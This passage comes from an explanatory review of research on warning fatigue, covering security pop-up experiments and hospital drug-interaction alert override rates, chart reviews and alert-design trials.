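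That experiment compared the designs after many repetitions but did not measure how much repetition had weakened their effect. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added groups that saw only a few pop-ups before the change. Repetition cut the share who responded to a plain pop-up to a third, while pop-ups that required swiping or retyping remained effective.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with the original software, using the plain and swipe designs. The table gives the share of people who pressed "no" the first time they should have, calculated from the counts that Busse and colleagues report for both studies.

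| Pop-up design and study | After 1 pop-up | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 2014 | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Plain, 2019 | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Swipe, 2014 | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Swipe, 2019 | 55% | 44% | 37% |

Swiping worked better than the plain pop-up at every point in both studies. But in the 2019 data, the share for swiping fell from 55% to 37% with repetition, a drop that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. Forced interaction seems to get more attention at first, but that higher level may or may not last.

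Swiping also takes time. People needed 37 seconds for their first swipe, mostly to work out what to do. With practice they needed less than five seconds, including three or four added by the swipe itself. That delay is trivial for a warning that appears once a month, but a doctor who sees 108 alerts would lose an extra five to seven minutes.

### What happens when mistakes cost money

In most of these experiments, people lost nothing by clicking through. Busse and colleagues ran a second study, with 1,236 people, to see whether a small loss would change their behavior. Each pop-up now appeared in front of an inspirational quotation and named the sender. One group earned 2.5 cents and another 10 cents for each message they opened from the University of Bonn, up to 50 cents. If they opened one from "Unknown", they lost everything they had earned. A third group had no money at stake.

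Compared with that group, wrong clicks fell by 12 percentage points with the smaller reward and by 14 with the larger one. After 20 routine pop-ups, wrong clicks rose by about 16 points among people with the plain design, but swiping removed nearly all of this increase. The paid study is therefore closer to the 2014 result on swiping than the replication is.

If a possible loss of 50 cents matters this much, experiments without any loss probably exaggerate how careless people are. But these tasks also make people seem more careful than they would be at work, because answering pop-ups was the participants' whole job, whereas a real warning interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. The experiments also present in minutes as many warnings as a doctor might see over weeks, leaving no time for recovery. They are better for comparing warning designs than for predicting what share of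 warnings people will ignore at work.

A small bonus is also not comparable to harm to a patient, and the online workers had no expert knowledge that might justify dismissing a warning.

### People who notice the danger and proceed anyway

Two other experiments in *Your Attention Please* measured both attention and decisions. In the larger one, 2,277 online workers who thought they were reviewing games saw a prompt to install software. The publisher was listed as "Microsoft" for some and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

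With the plain window, people installed the software about as often from the false publisher (61%) as from the real one (63%). When they had to retype the publisher's name, 32% installed the false version and 60% the real one. Retyping therefore stopped many dangerous installations with little effect on legitimate ones.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people to pick out the publisher's name from a list. Of the 53 who had installed the false version from the plain window, 44 could not identify it. Of the 31 who had installed it after retyping the name, only eight could not. The other 23 had installed the software even after typing the misspelled name, and could still recognize that name. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling but went ahead often said their antivirus program made them feel safe.

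In the smaller experiment, a window asked for permission to access the user's files. In one design, an animated highlight drew attention to the permission while the button stayed disabled. When the researchers lengthened the wait from five seconds to ten, approvals of a dangerous request fell from 27% to 19%, but approvals of a harmless request also fell, from 36% to 24%. The groups had only about 35 people each, so the figures are rough, but the longer wait seems to have made people less likely to approve any request without helping them tell the two apart. Measuring only dangerous approvals would have made the longer wait look like a success.

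In *Security Messages*, Eargle (2017) also found signs of both inattention and choice. In a study of 510 online workers, people generally heeded browser warnings more often if the warnings included a photograph of a frightened or disgusted face. Another study varied the penalty for ignoring a warning, and Eargle concluded that people were mostly weighing one risk against another. A more striking design can help people who overlook a warning, but those who have read it and decided to take the risk need a reason to change their minds.

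## Hospital records and interviews: how often alerts are overridden, and by whom

Ordering software records every alert and what the doctor did next, so hospitals have counted millions of responses to real warnings, most of them about drug interactions.

### Why the pooled override rates differ

*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, covers 34 studies from the United States, Asia and Europe. Doctors in these studies overrode between 55% and 98% of drug-interaction alerts.

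O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Their review was still an unpublished preprint in March 2026. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and reported a rate of 90%. The confidence intervals of the two pooled rates barely overlap (73.0% to 86.7% and 85% to 95%).

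The two teams selected different studies, which matters a lot because the studies' results vary so much. The 2024 analysis has an I² of 100%, which means that practically all of the variation among its studies is estimated to reflect real differences between them rather than chance. The average therefore depends heavily on which hospitals are included and is a poor guide to the rate at any one of them.

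How the rates are averaged can also change the result. Villa Zapata and colleagues list 29 studies with an override rate. The average is 81% if each study counts equally but 90% if each alert does, because one study of ten American sites, with an override rate of 91%, supplied about three-quarters of the four million alerts. These averages match the two published figures, but that may be a coincidence, since a meta-analysis doesn't normally weight every alert equally.

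Even the same alerts can produce two override rates. Two of the listed studies, both from Massachusetts, cover exactly 24,849 alerts over three years, the number Slight and colleagues report for the Boston practices. One has an override rate of 60% and the other 55%, the lowest on the list. The researchers presumably counted overrides differently. Villa Zapata and colleagues attribute the wide range of rates to inconsistent definitions, short study periods and differences in which interactions each hospital considers important.

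The rules behind the alerts probably matter more. The Boston practices had screened out many unimportant warnings, which may be why their doctors accepted 40% of the rest. At Leuven, Van De Sijpe and colleagues counted 38,409 "very severe" alerts between 2019 and 2021, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Half of these alerts were about the two kinds of blood thinner that doctors often switch between, so one badly timed rule can account for much of a hospital's override rate.

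An influential earlier review, cited by Ancker and colleagues, found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Some individual hospitals do fit the expectation that override rates are higher where there are more alerts. In Villa Zapata and colleagues' list, a Japanese hospital had 170 alerts in a year and an override rate of 65%, while a hospital in Tel Aviv had 145,103 and a rate of 95%. But hospitals differ in too many other ways for such comparisons to be good evidence about fatigue.

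### A comparison of 112 clinicians

Ancker and colleagues avoided some of these differences by comparing clinicians who worked for the same organization and used the same software. They studied 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can prescribe) at the Institute for Family Health, which runs health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed these clinicians 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and drug allergies. The reminders recommended care such as vaccines, cancer screening or diabetes tests, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record.

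To test for overload, the researchers checked whether clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts were less likely to accept alerts. There were over a million alerts, too many to check by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. For the median clinician, repeats made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts.

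The table divides the clinicians at the median of each measure and gives the share of reminders that each half accepted.

| Measure | Median | Clinicians above the median | Clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per year | 790 | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26% | 17.0% | 25.4% |
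| Drug alerts per visit | 0.7 | 22.7% | 19.8% |

With other factors held constant, clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. These are relative changes, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more reminder per visit. The number of patients or visits made no real difference.

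The study compared different clinicians. It didn't test whether the same clinician accepts fewer reminders during a visit with four than during a visit with three, though the result is often read as the effect of adding a reminder. Accepting few reminders could also cause a clinician to get more reminders and more repeats, because an ignored reminder, such as one about a vaccine, may come back at the patient's next visit.

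The workload finding is also weaker than it looks, because annual totals measure how much someone worked for the organization, not how rushed they were. A clinician who works two days a week may see few patients in a year and still be short of time with each one. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

After Ancker and colleagues adjusted for other factors, clinicians who received one more drug alert per visit were nearly twice as likely to accept reminders, which overload does not easily explain. The researchers suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many medicines, explains this result. A similar unmeasured difference could also explain the 30% figure.

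Messages that health authorities send to clinicians also provide evidence that volume matters. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* found that each additional message per week lowered clinicians' odds of recalling the content of a study message by 41%. Forgetting a message is different from dismissing an alert, but having too much to read could cause both.

### Nurse practitioners, physicians and repeated drug alerts

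The clinicians in New York accepted hardly any drug alerts: their median acceptance rate was 0.0%, so they overrode alerts even more often than clinicians in the hospitals that Villa Zapata and colleagues listed.

Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as physicians did, but both groups overrode more than 99% of them. The acceptance rates were 0.9% and 0.2%, so a clinician who receives 1,000 drug alerts a year, close to the median in this study, would accept nine at the nurse practitioners' rate and two at the physicians' rate. The ratio is imprecise because there were only 19 nurse practitioners. After adjustment it was 4.6, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 12. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or feel less sure of their pharmacology. The two professions accepted reminders at similar rates.

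Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% for those who first accepted it. About a third of drug alerts were repeats, so a good part of the override count is the same decision recorded again. Ancker and colleagues recommend showing clinicians fewer repeats, which might spare them many interruptions without hiding new information.

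### Does the response to a new alert fade?

To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues checked whether clinicians accepted new reminders less often over time. Only six of the reminders introduced during the study had enough data, which came from 46 clinicians. Acceptance of a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 peaked early and then fell, but by late in the season many of these patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

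*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) did find a decline. For 36 weeks, 178 physicians received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7% with each "time period" and was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Ancker and colleagues describe this as a fall of 2.7% a week, from about 50% to about 35%, but losing 2.7% every week for 36 weeks would take a rate of 50% down to about 19%. A period of two to four weeks would fit better, so the decline was probably slower than the weekly figure suggests.

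Several differences between the studies could explain why only one found a decline:

- The recruitment alert started from a response rate of about 50%, which left plenty of room to fall. The New York clinicians accepted only about a fifth of their reminders and received more than 4,000 of them a year. They may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before any of the six new ones appeared. In the laboratory, Vance and colleagues found that habituation to one message can spread to a new one that looks similar.
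- The recruitment alert may have become less useful. As the weeks passed, physicians would have already considered many of the suitable patients, much as the flu reminder kept appearing for people who had been vaccinated. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, a news report on this research, referrals to the trial fell faster than responses did. Physicians who were running out of suitable patients would produce that pattern, but so would physicians who answered without much thought.
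- A modest decline is easier to detect in 178 physicians who all receive the same alert than in 46 clinicians and six different reminders.

The second explanation is the biggest problem for interpreting the decline as habituation. Everyone in the analysis received the alerts, so there was no comparison group to show how many useful referrals remained. The New York result is equally weak evidence against habituation, because six reminders with mixed trends can't rule out a decline of a few percent a month.

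Few researchers have followed the same system for long. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) includes 67 papers on hospital systems. Nearly half of the data came from the first six months after a system's introduction, and only five papers covered more than one period. Reports of clinicians working around a system's limitations came from systems that were at least five years old, so short studies would miss this behavior.

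### Measuring alert fatigue

Neither the New York study nor the recruitment study recorded which alerts deserved a response, so neither could measure alert fatigue in the strict sense. This limitation is common. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians, and only one stated how to determine whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, so it could not test whether more alerts cause more fatigue. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

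Ray and colleagues would instead look for a sustained drop from a baseline in appropriate responses, after controlling for other influences. They acknowledge that this measure still needs testing. To use it, a hospital would need experts to judge a sample of responses at the start and again later, and few hospitals do this even once.

A baseline for measuring fatigue is also hard to establish. In the brain-scanning experiments, activity in visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning, whereas Ray and colleagues assume that fatigue takes some time to build up. If attention at work falls as fast as that activity did, a baseline from the first month would already include most of the loss. A hospital that has used its software for ten years has no pre-alert period to use as a baseline.

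Ray and colleagues also describe a rougher check that uses existing data. If doctors are tired of alerts in general, they should override all kinds at similar rates. In one study they discuss, inappropriate overrides were most common for drug-interaction alerts, but doctors overrode other kinds of alerts more often. The doctors may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. If so, stating the severity more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

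Override rates for different kinds of alert can be compared reliably only within one hospital, because rates for the same kind vary widely between studies. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports ranges of 46% to 95% for allergy alerts, 56% to 96% for drug interaction alerts and 82% to 97% for dose alerts. Variation this large would hide most differences between kinds of alert.

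*Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations* reports a randomized trial that tested whether the difference between the group with reminders and the control group changed over time. This comparison would help with a case like the flu reminder, because vaccinations elsewhere would affect both groups, but it wouldn't explain why the reminders had lost their effect.

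### Twenty junior doctors on where their attention fails

For their 2026 study, Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals. The doctors described four points at which an alert can fail to influence a decision.

First, a doctor may not notice the alert. This happened mainly with passive alerts, but one doctor also described interruptive ones as "part of the furniture". Second, the doctor may read only enough to recognize the type of alert from its title, color or layout. Third, the doctor may rely on a conclusion from an earlier reading. One participant recalled reading an alert properly the first time, but by the next day they had forgotten which drugs it mentioned and remembered only that it wasn't relevant. Fourth, the doctor may click without deciding anything, which another participant compared to playing whack-a-mole.

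The doctors often didn't feel tired when they dismissed a familiar alert at a glance, and they saw doing so as efficient. They found alerts more tiring when they had to work out what the alert meant and what to do. Some said this effort eventually led them to override those alerts quickly too. The speed of an override therefore doesn't reliably show whether a doctor is struggling. Dismissing alerts at a glance also carries a risk, since participants said that allergy and interaction alerts often look the same.

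The interviews help to interpret the New York figures. The doctors complained about repetition, irrelevance and several alerts at once, with one describing up to ten in a single encounter, but rarely about the total number of alerts. Ancker and colleagues likewise found that clinicians who received more repeats and more reminders per visit were less likely to accept them. But the doctors also said that time pressure made them dismiss alerts, and one said that fatigue came "in waves" during busy periods, which an annual count of visits would not show.

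On habituation, the interviews are closer to the laboratory findings than to the New York records. Participants said that alerts made them anxious at first but that the anxiety wore off. Some became more careful after making an error, then less careful again once nothing had gone wrong for a while. One doubted that a new color would help for long, because after 20 appearances in a day "you just stop paying attention to it". The phone experiment by Vance and colleagues is more encouraging about changing a warning's appearance, but its students saw fewer than five warnings a day.

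Seniority affected how doctors responded to alerts in ways that a log would not show. Many participants believed that senior doctors had more alert fatigue, but the more experienced doctors said they had less than when they were junior, because they now knew enough to judge an alert quickly. One admitted to often choosing "advice ignored" as a junior without understanding why. New doctors also learned from watching colleagues click alerts away with open annoyance.

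Junior doctors often enter orders that someone else has decided on. Participants said they clicked through alerts automatically when a senior doctor had told them to prescribe the drug. The junior doctor sees the warning but has little power to change the decision, and the senior doctor never sees it. Alerts sent to a whole team had a similar problem, since each member could leave them to the others. A doctor who expected to be legally responsible for any error gave more attention to an alert about discharge medication.

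The doctors also judged an alert's importance by how easily they could close it. One reasoned that a vital warning wouldn't have a "not now" button. Another said that having to give a reason for overriding forced people to at least skim the text. Clinicians at a Boston hospital similarly wanted the interruption to match the danger. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one said that false positives were "tolerable" for more serious problems, which is consistent with the theory of costs and benefits.

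The accounts of twenty volunteer doctors from urban hospitals can show that these lapses happen, but not how common they are. Newton and colleagues didn't compare the accounts with system records, and people can't reliably report alerts they never noticed.

### What a log leaves out

A log can record how long an alert stayed on the screen, but not whether the doctor read it. *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology* used alerts about drugs that may not suit a patient's genes. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds, with a range of two to 68 seconds, but there were only 26 alerts. Seven seconds is long enough to read a short warning, but a clinician could also spend that time looking for the button that closes it.

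The reason a doctor selects for an override is also weak evidence of whether the override was right. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a year of records from a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. The doctors said they would monitor the patient in 33% of overrides and adjust the dose in 27%. In another 26%, they said the patient had already tolerated the combination, and in 13% they gave no reason. They cited a lack of reasonable alternatives in only 13 of the 6,551 overrides.

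Alanazi and colleagues took doctors' promises to monitor or adjust as a sign that the doctors were ready to deal with the consequences, but the records don't show whether they kept those promises.

The logs provide the least evidence about harm. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five assessed clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* covers research from 1990 through 2024 that compared care with and without these alerts. It includes eight studies and describes the effect on patients as unproven.

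Villa Zapata and colleagues suggest that hospitals count the alerts linked to reports of actual harm. Someone would have to go through the medical records and establish that the interaction, rather than the illness or another drug, caused the injury. This is especially hard outside hospitals, where nearly 30% of their studies took place, because doctors there often don't find out what happened to the patient after the prescription.

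## Chart reviews: how many overrides were mistakes

In a chart review, researchers take a sample of overridden alerts, read each patient's record and judge whether the override was appropriate, using criteria they set in advance. Often two reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, work independently and then discuss any disagreements. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review, covers 23 studies of overrides, 15 of which report the share of overrides judged appropriate.

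### Mistakes per 100 alerts

One of the largest chart reviews is Nanji and colleagues' study of Boston outpatients. Doctors received 157,483 medication alerts and overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed 600 of these overrides and judged 53% appropriate.

Of every 100 alerts, doctors heeded about 47, overrode 28 rightly and overrode 25 wrongly, so nearly half of the overrides were mistakes. About 8% of medication orders set off an alert, which means there were about two mistaken overrides per 100 orders, or about 39,000 over the three years of the study.

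This calculation assumes that the 600 overrides were typical of all 82,889. The mix of alerts in the sample matters a lot, because 92% of allergy alert overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% for renal alerts, which warn that a drug or dose may not suit the patient's kidneys.

In a later study at a 793-bed teaching hospital, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate, which implies roughly 29 mistakes per 100 alerts. The override rate was about 20 percentage points higher than among outpatients, but the number of mistakes per 100 alerts was only slightly higher. This comparison is rough because the 60% figure includes other kinds of alert, and the results differed greatly by kind. The reviewers approved 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts but only 2% of overrides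 of renal alerts.

### Doctors who promised to monitor the patient

Slight and colleagues reviewed drug-interaction overrides in the Boston primary care practices, where doctors had to choose a reason for each override. They picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each, 496 in all. They judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. Among the 158 mistakes, 45 put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 of serotonin syndrome and 26 of damage to the heart. More than half of the clinicians had made at least three mistakes in their eight overrides.

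The researchers also checked whether doctors had done what they said they would. A doctor who promised monitoring had to order the test within three days for methotrexate, for example, or two weeks for digoxin. Doctors met the standard in 43 (35.5%) of the 121 appropriate overrides where they had promised monitoring. They followed through more often when they had promised to adjust the dose, doing so in 21 of 35 cases (60%). Staff physicians, the more experienced group, made 61% of the overrides without follow-through and 31% of those with it.

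The share of overrides counted as appropriate falls from 68% to 43% if the doctor must also have followed through. The stricter count matters because promised monitoring protects the patient only if somebody orders the test.

The 68% also seems to depend on which reason the doctor clicked. The reviewers' first screen classed overrides as inappropriate if the drug pair carried certain serious risks, unless the doctor had chosen "already tolerated", "no reasonable alternatives" or "other", in which case the record went forward for a closer reading. Judging by the published counts, all 78 "already tolerated" overrides and all 80 unexplained "other" overrides ended up in the appropriate group, but 97 of the 218 overrides in which the doctor promised to monitor the patient did not. The closer reading covered only the appropriate group, so nobody checked whether those 97 patients got their tests,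 and some of these "mistakes" may have been careful decisions.

Part of the problem is how the software handles the reasons doctors give for overriding alerts. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the available reasons are promises to act later, which the doctor must remember to keep after the alert closes. With other reasons, the doctor leaves the problem to a colleague, who often can't see the reason. Typed reasons can be worse. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 13,461 free-text entries at two Saudi hospitals and found that 68% were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

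### The most dangerous drug pairs after a change of software

Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied a year of alerts at an academic health center that had recently introduced a new record system. The alerts covered high-priority drug interactions, including the most severe ones, which had previously been designated hard stops. Clinicians overrode 95.7% of the 16,011 alerts overall and 87.3% (193) of those for the most severe interactions.

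The reviewers assessed all 193 of these overrides and judged only one appropriate. That result was perhaps almost guaranteed, since anyone who thinks a drug pair deserves a hard stop will rarely approve an override. For the other interactions, they reviewed a sample of 371 overrides and judged 68.7% appropriate.

The published overall figure, 45.4% appropriate, gives too much weight to the most severe interactions, which made up a third of the reviewed sample but only 1.3% of all overrides. Weighting each group by its actual size raises the figure to about 68%. This is a better estimate of how often these clinicians were right, but it barely reflects the 192 mistakes with the most dangerous pairs.

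### Harm after appropriate and mistaken overrides

An adverse drug event is an injury from the use of a medicine. To connect overrides with harm, reviewers search the record for the kind of injury the alert warned about, such as a slow heartbeat after a digoxin alert.

Adrian Wong's team reviewed 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Among patients who received the drug, there were 2.7 adverse events per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 mistaken ones.

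This comparison leaves out orders that never reached a patient. Based on the published rates, patients received the drug after only about 80 of the 450 mistaken overrides, compared with about 1,550 of the 2,000 appropriate ones. With all overrides included, there were about three events per 100 mistaken ones and two per 100 appropriate ones.

Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) found the same thing in their study of alerts about unusually high doses, *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*. Patients received the drug after 63% of the appropriate overrides but only 13% of the mistaken ones. The researchers suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught many of the errors in time.

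| Study | Events per 100 overrides where the patient got the drug: appropriate | The same: mistaken | Events per 100 of all overrides: appropriate | The same: mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong's team, five kinds of alert in intensive care | 2.7 | 16.5 | about 2 | about 3 |
| Wong and colleagues, high doses in intensive care | 1.3 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Edrees and colleagues, high-priority interactions | 4.3 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

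The two right-hand columns are calculated from the published figures. The left-hand pair better reflects the danger of the mistaken order itself, while the right-hand pair describes what happened in a hospital where other people also check orders. Where pharmacists and nurses don't check the doctor's orders, the results would probably be closer to the left-hand pair.

The evidence for high doses is very thin. The rate of 5.0 comes from one event among 20 overrides, in a patient with a kidney injury whose antibiotic dose nobody had reduced. Wong and colleagues report the difference as highly significant (p < 0.001). But if the study's 11 events had fallen at random among the 811 overrides where patients received the drug, at least one would have landed among those 20 about a quarter of the time.

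The other ten events followed appropriate overrides, and the researchers judged all of them unpreventable. In the study of five kinds of alert, about three-quarters of the 56 events also followed appropriate overrides. An appropriate override is less risky than a mistaken one, but appropriate overrides are much more common. A hospital could therefore eliminate every mistaken override and still have most of these injuries.

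In 36 of the 56 events, the sign of harm was a lengthened QTc interval, a heart-tracing measurement that indicates a higher risk of a dangerous rhythm, rather than an injury in the everyday sense. The reviewers considered only four of the 56 events definitely due to the drug. One event they considered possibly due to the drug was fatal. The patient, who already had a very long QTc interval and was taking an antiviral drug at home, received two new drugs, trazodone and quetiapine. The combination of the antiviral and trazodone had set off the alert. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later.

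Edrees and colleagues found stronger evidence of a link, with about 20 events after mistaken overrides and nine after appropriate ones. But none of these studies can show that the override caused the harm, because very sick patients may be more likely both to receive a risky combination and to deteriorate for other reasons.

### Why the published rates run from 3% to over 90%

O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% between studies. The low figure matches a result from Van De Sijpe and colleagues, who report that pharmacists in Leuven made a recommendation in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. The pharmacists reviewed overrides as part of their daily work, and a pharmacist may let a doubtful decision pass if it isn't worth a note in the record. In addition, half of the alerts concerned the two blood thinners that doctors often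 switch between.

At the other extreme, Poly, Islam and Li, in *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, judged 489 of 500 overrides (98%) at a Taipei hospital to be mistakes. The software, MedGuard, warned that a drug didn't suit the patient's recorded illness, and two of the researchers compared the prescriptions with a standard reference work and guidelines. One override involved amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, for a man with a narrowed neck artery. The prescription would have been sensible if he also had high blood pressure that nobody had entered in the record. All three researchers were affiliated with the company behind MedGuard, which benefits if the alerts seem right.

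Reviewers' criteria can change the result even for the same alerts. According to the 2020 review, 12% of drug-interaction overrides were appropriate in Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study, compared with 68% in the study by Slight and colleagues. Both studies cover outpatients in the same Boston network from 2009 to 2011, report a 60% override rate for these alerts, and share several researchers. Slight and colleagues also sampled the heaviest overriders, whose overrides should have been appropriate less often than average. Unless the review copied a figure wrongly, most of the gap must come from how the reviewers judged. The gap is smaller for renal alerts, where the review gives 12% for Nanji and colleagues and 29% for another study of Boston outpatients over the same period. That study is apparently *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*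 (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014).

Reviewers can agree closely and still use the wrong criteria, because two people who apply the same rule will agree with each other even if the rule is too strict. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The review reports very high values, from 0.79 to 0.97.

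The alerts themselves also affect the result, and the spread between kinds of alert is wide:

| Kind of alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate, across the studies in the 2020 review |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |
| Renal | 12% to 88% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 14% to 57% |

Doctors can appear to improve simply because their alerts get worse. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, studied intensive care at the same Boston hospital under its older software, which the staff had tailored over many years, and found that 27% of renal overrides were appropriate. After the hospital bought a commercial system, the share rose to 87.5%. Half of the renal overrides under the new system were of warnings about routine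 doses of potassium and magnesium, which the old system had not issued and which doctors were nearly always right to dismiss.

Reviewers also have more time than the doctor did, and the record often shows them how the patient fared. Knowing the outcome can make them judge an override too harshly or too leniently, depending on whether the patient did badly. Wong and colleagues guarded against one form of this bias by not telling the people who assessed harm whether the override had been appropriate. They don't describe a similar precaution for the people who judged the overrides. Criteria fixed in advance help, but they can't account for everything a doctor learned at the bedside and never wrote down.

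### Serious alerts lost among justified overrides

Most overrides can be appropriate even when the override rate is very high. EHRIntelligence, a health technology news site, reported on a later study at Brigham and Women's in which doctors overrode all 42,195 renal alerts they received. Reviewers judged 90.5% of the overrides appropriate for alerts to change the dose, and 76.5% for alerts to avoid the drug. If those shares hold for all the alerts, about 4,700 of the overrides were mistakes.

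Alsaidan and colleagues found that doctors in the Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. The researchers reviewed 307 of these overrides and found that 79.5% were appropriate. Their sample had similar numbers of most kinds of alert, although 80% of all the alerts were about duplicate drugs. Weighting each kind by how often it occurred raises the appropriate share to about 87%.

Drug allergies were the worst category. Reviewers judged 14 of 37 overrides of ordinary allergy alerts to be mistakes, along with 21 of 37 overrides of alerts for newly recorded allergies. If these shares hold for all such overrides, doctors made about 4,600 mistakes, some of which could have exposed a patient to a severe allergic reaction. These mistakes would be about 0.1% of the hospitals' overrides, so avoiding all of them would hardly change the average.

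In Boston, by contrast, allergy alerts were among the safest to dismiss. AHRQ PSNet summarizes a study there in which reviewers approved more than 96% of allergy overrides, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. A hospital that silenced its allergy alerts because of the Boston figures could therefore make a serious mistake.

Dangerous exceptions can also occur within a single kind of alert. In the study of high doses, 88.8% of overrides were appropriate, including all 262 for insulin infusions. But 15 of the 1,418 overrides were for orders that appeared to contain data-entry errors, such as an extra zero at the end of a dose. A dose alert should be best at catching such errors.

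Most chart reviews examine only overrides, so they can't show what share of the important alerts doctors heeded. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed both overridden and apparently heeded alerts in a Seoul emergency department. The alerts were passive, and the researchers chose 20 that doctors often overrode. If a doctor cancelled an order but entered it again within 48 hours, they counted it as an override, though the log alone would have recorded it as compliance.

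Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and the reviewers considered 340 of those overrides (96%) justified. But the other 15 overridden alerts were more than half of the 28 relevant ones. In another eight cases, the doctor wrongly followed an irrelevant alert, which a count of overrides would not include.

The researchers drew these cases at random, but only from the 20 alerts they had chosen, so the results may not hold for the department's other alerts. The exact numbers are also uncertain because the reviewers agreed only weakly on whether the doctors had responded well (kappa was 0.28). The records can't show whether the doctors read the 15 relevant alerts and disagreed, or never took them in. The second could happen if, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes, false alarms make overriding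 a habit that doctors then apply to true alerts too.

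## Hospital trials and comparisons: which alert designs change decisions

A hospital that wants doctors to heed more of its serious alerts can rank alerts, remove the less useful ones, make alerts harder to dismiss, or send them to someone else. Researchers have tried all four, usually judging success by the acceptance rate, the share of alerts after which the doctor changes the order. Few also checked whether patients did better.

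### Ranking alerts by severity

The main evidence for tiering alerts by severity is a comparison of two academic hospitals. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, analyzed 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005. Both hospitals used the same service to check orders for interactions, but only one varied how it displayed alerts by severity, with a hard stop for the most severe. Doctors at that hospital accepted 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other.

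Doctors accepted 100% of the most serious alerts when alerts were tiered and 34% when they were not. The tiered system had a hard stop for these alerts, and its log counted every doctor it blocked as having accepted the alert. The 100% figure is therefore not evidence that tiering made doctors more attentive.

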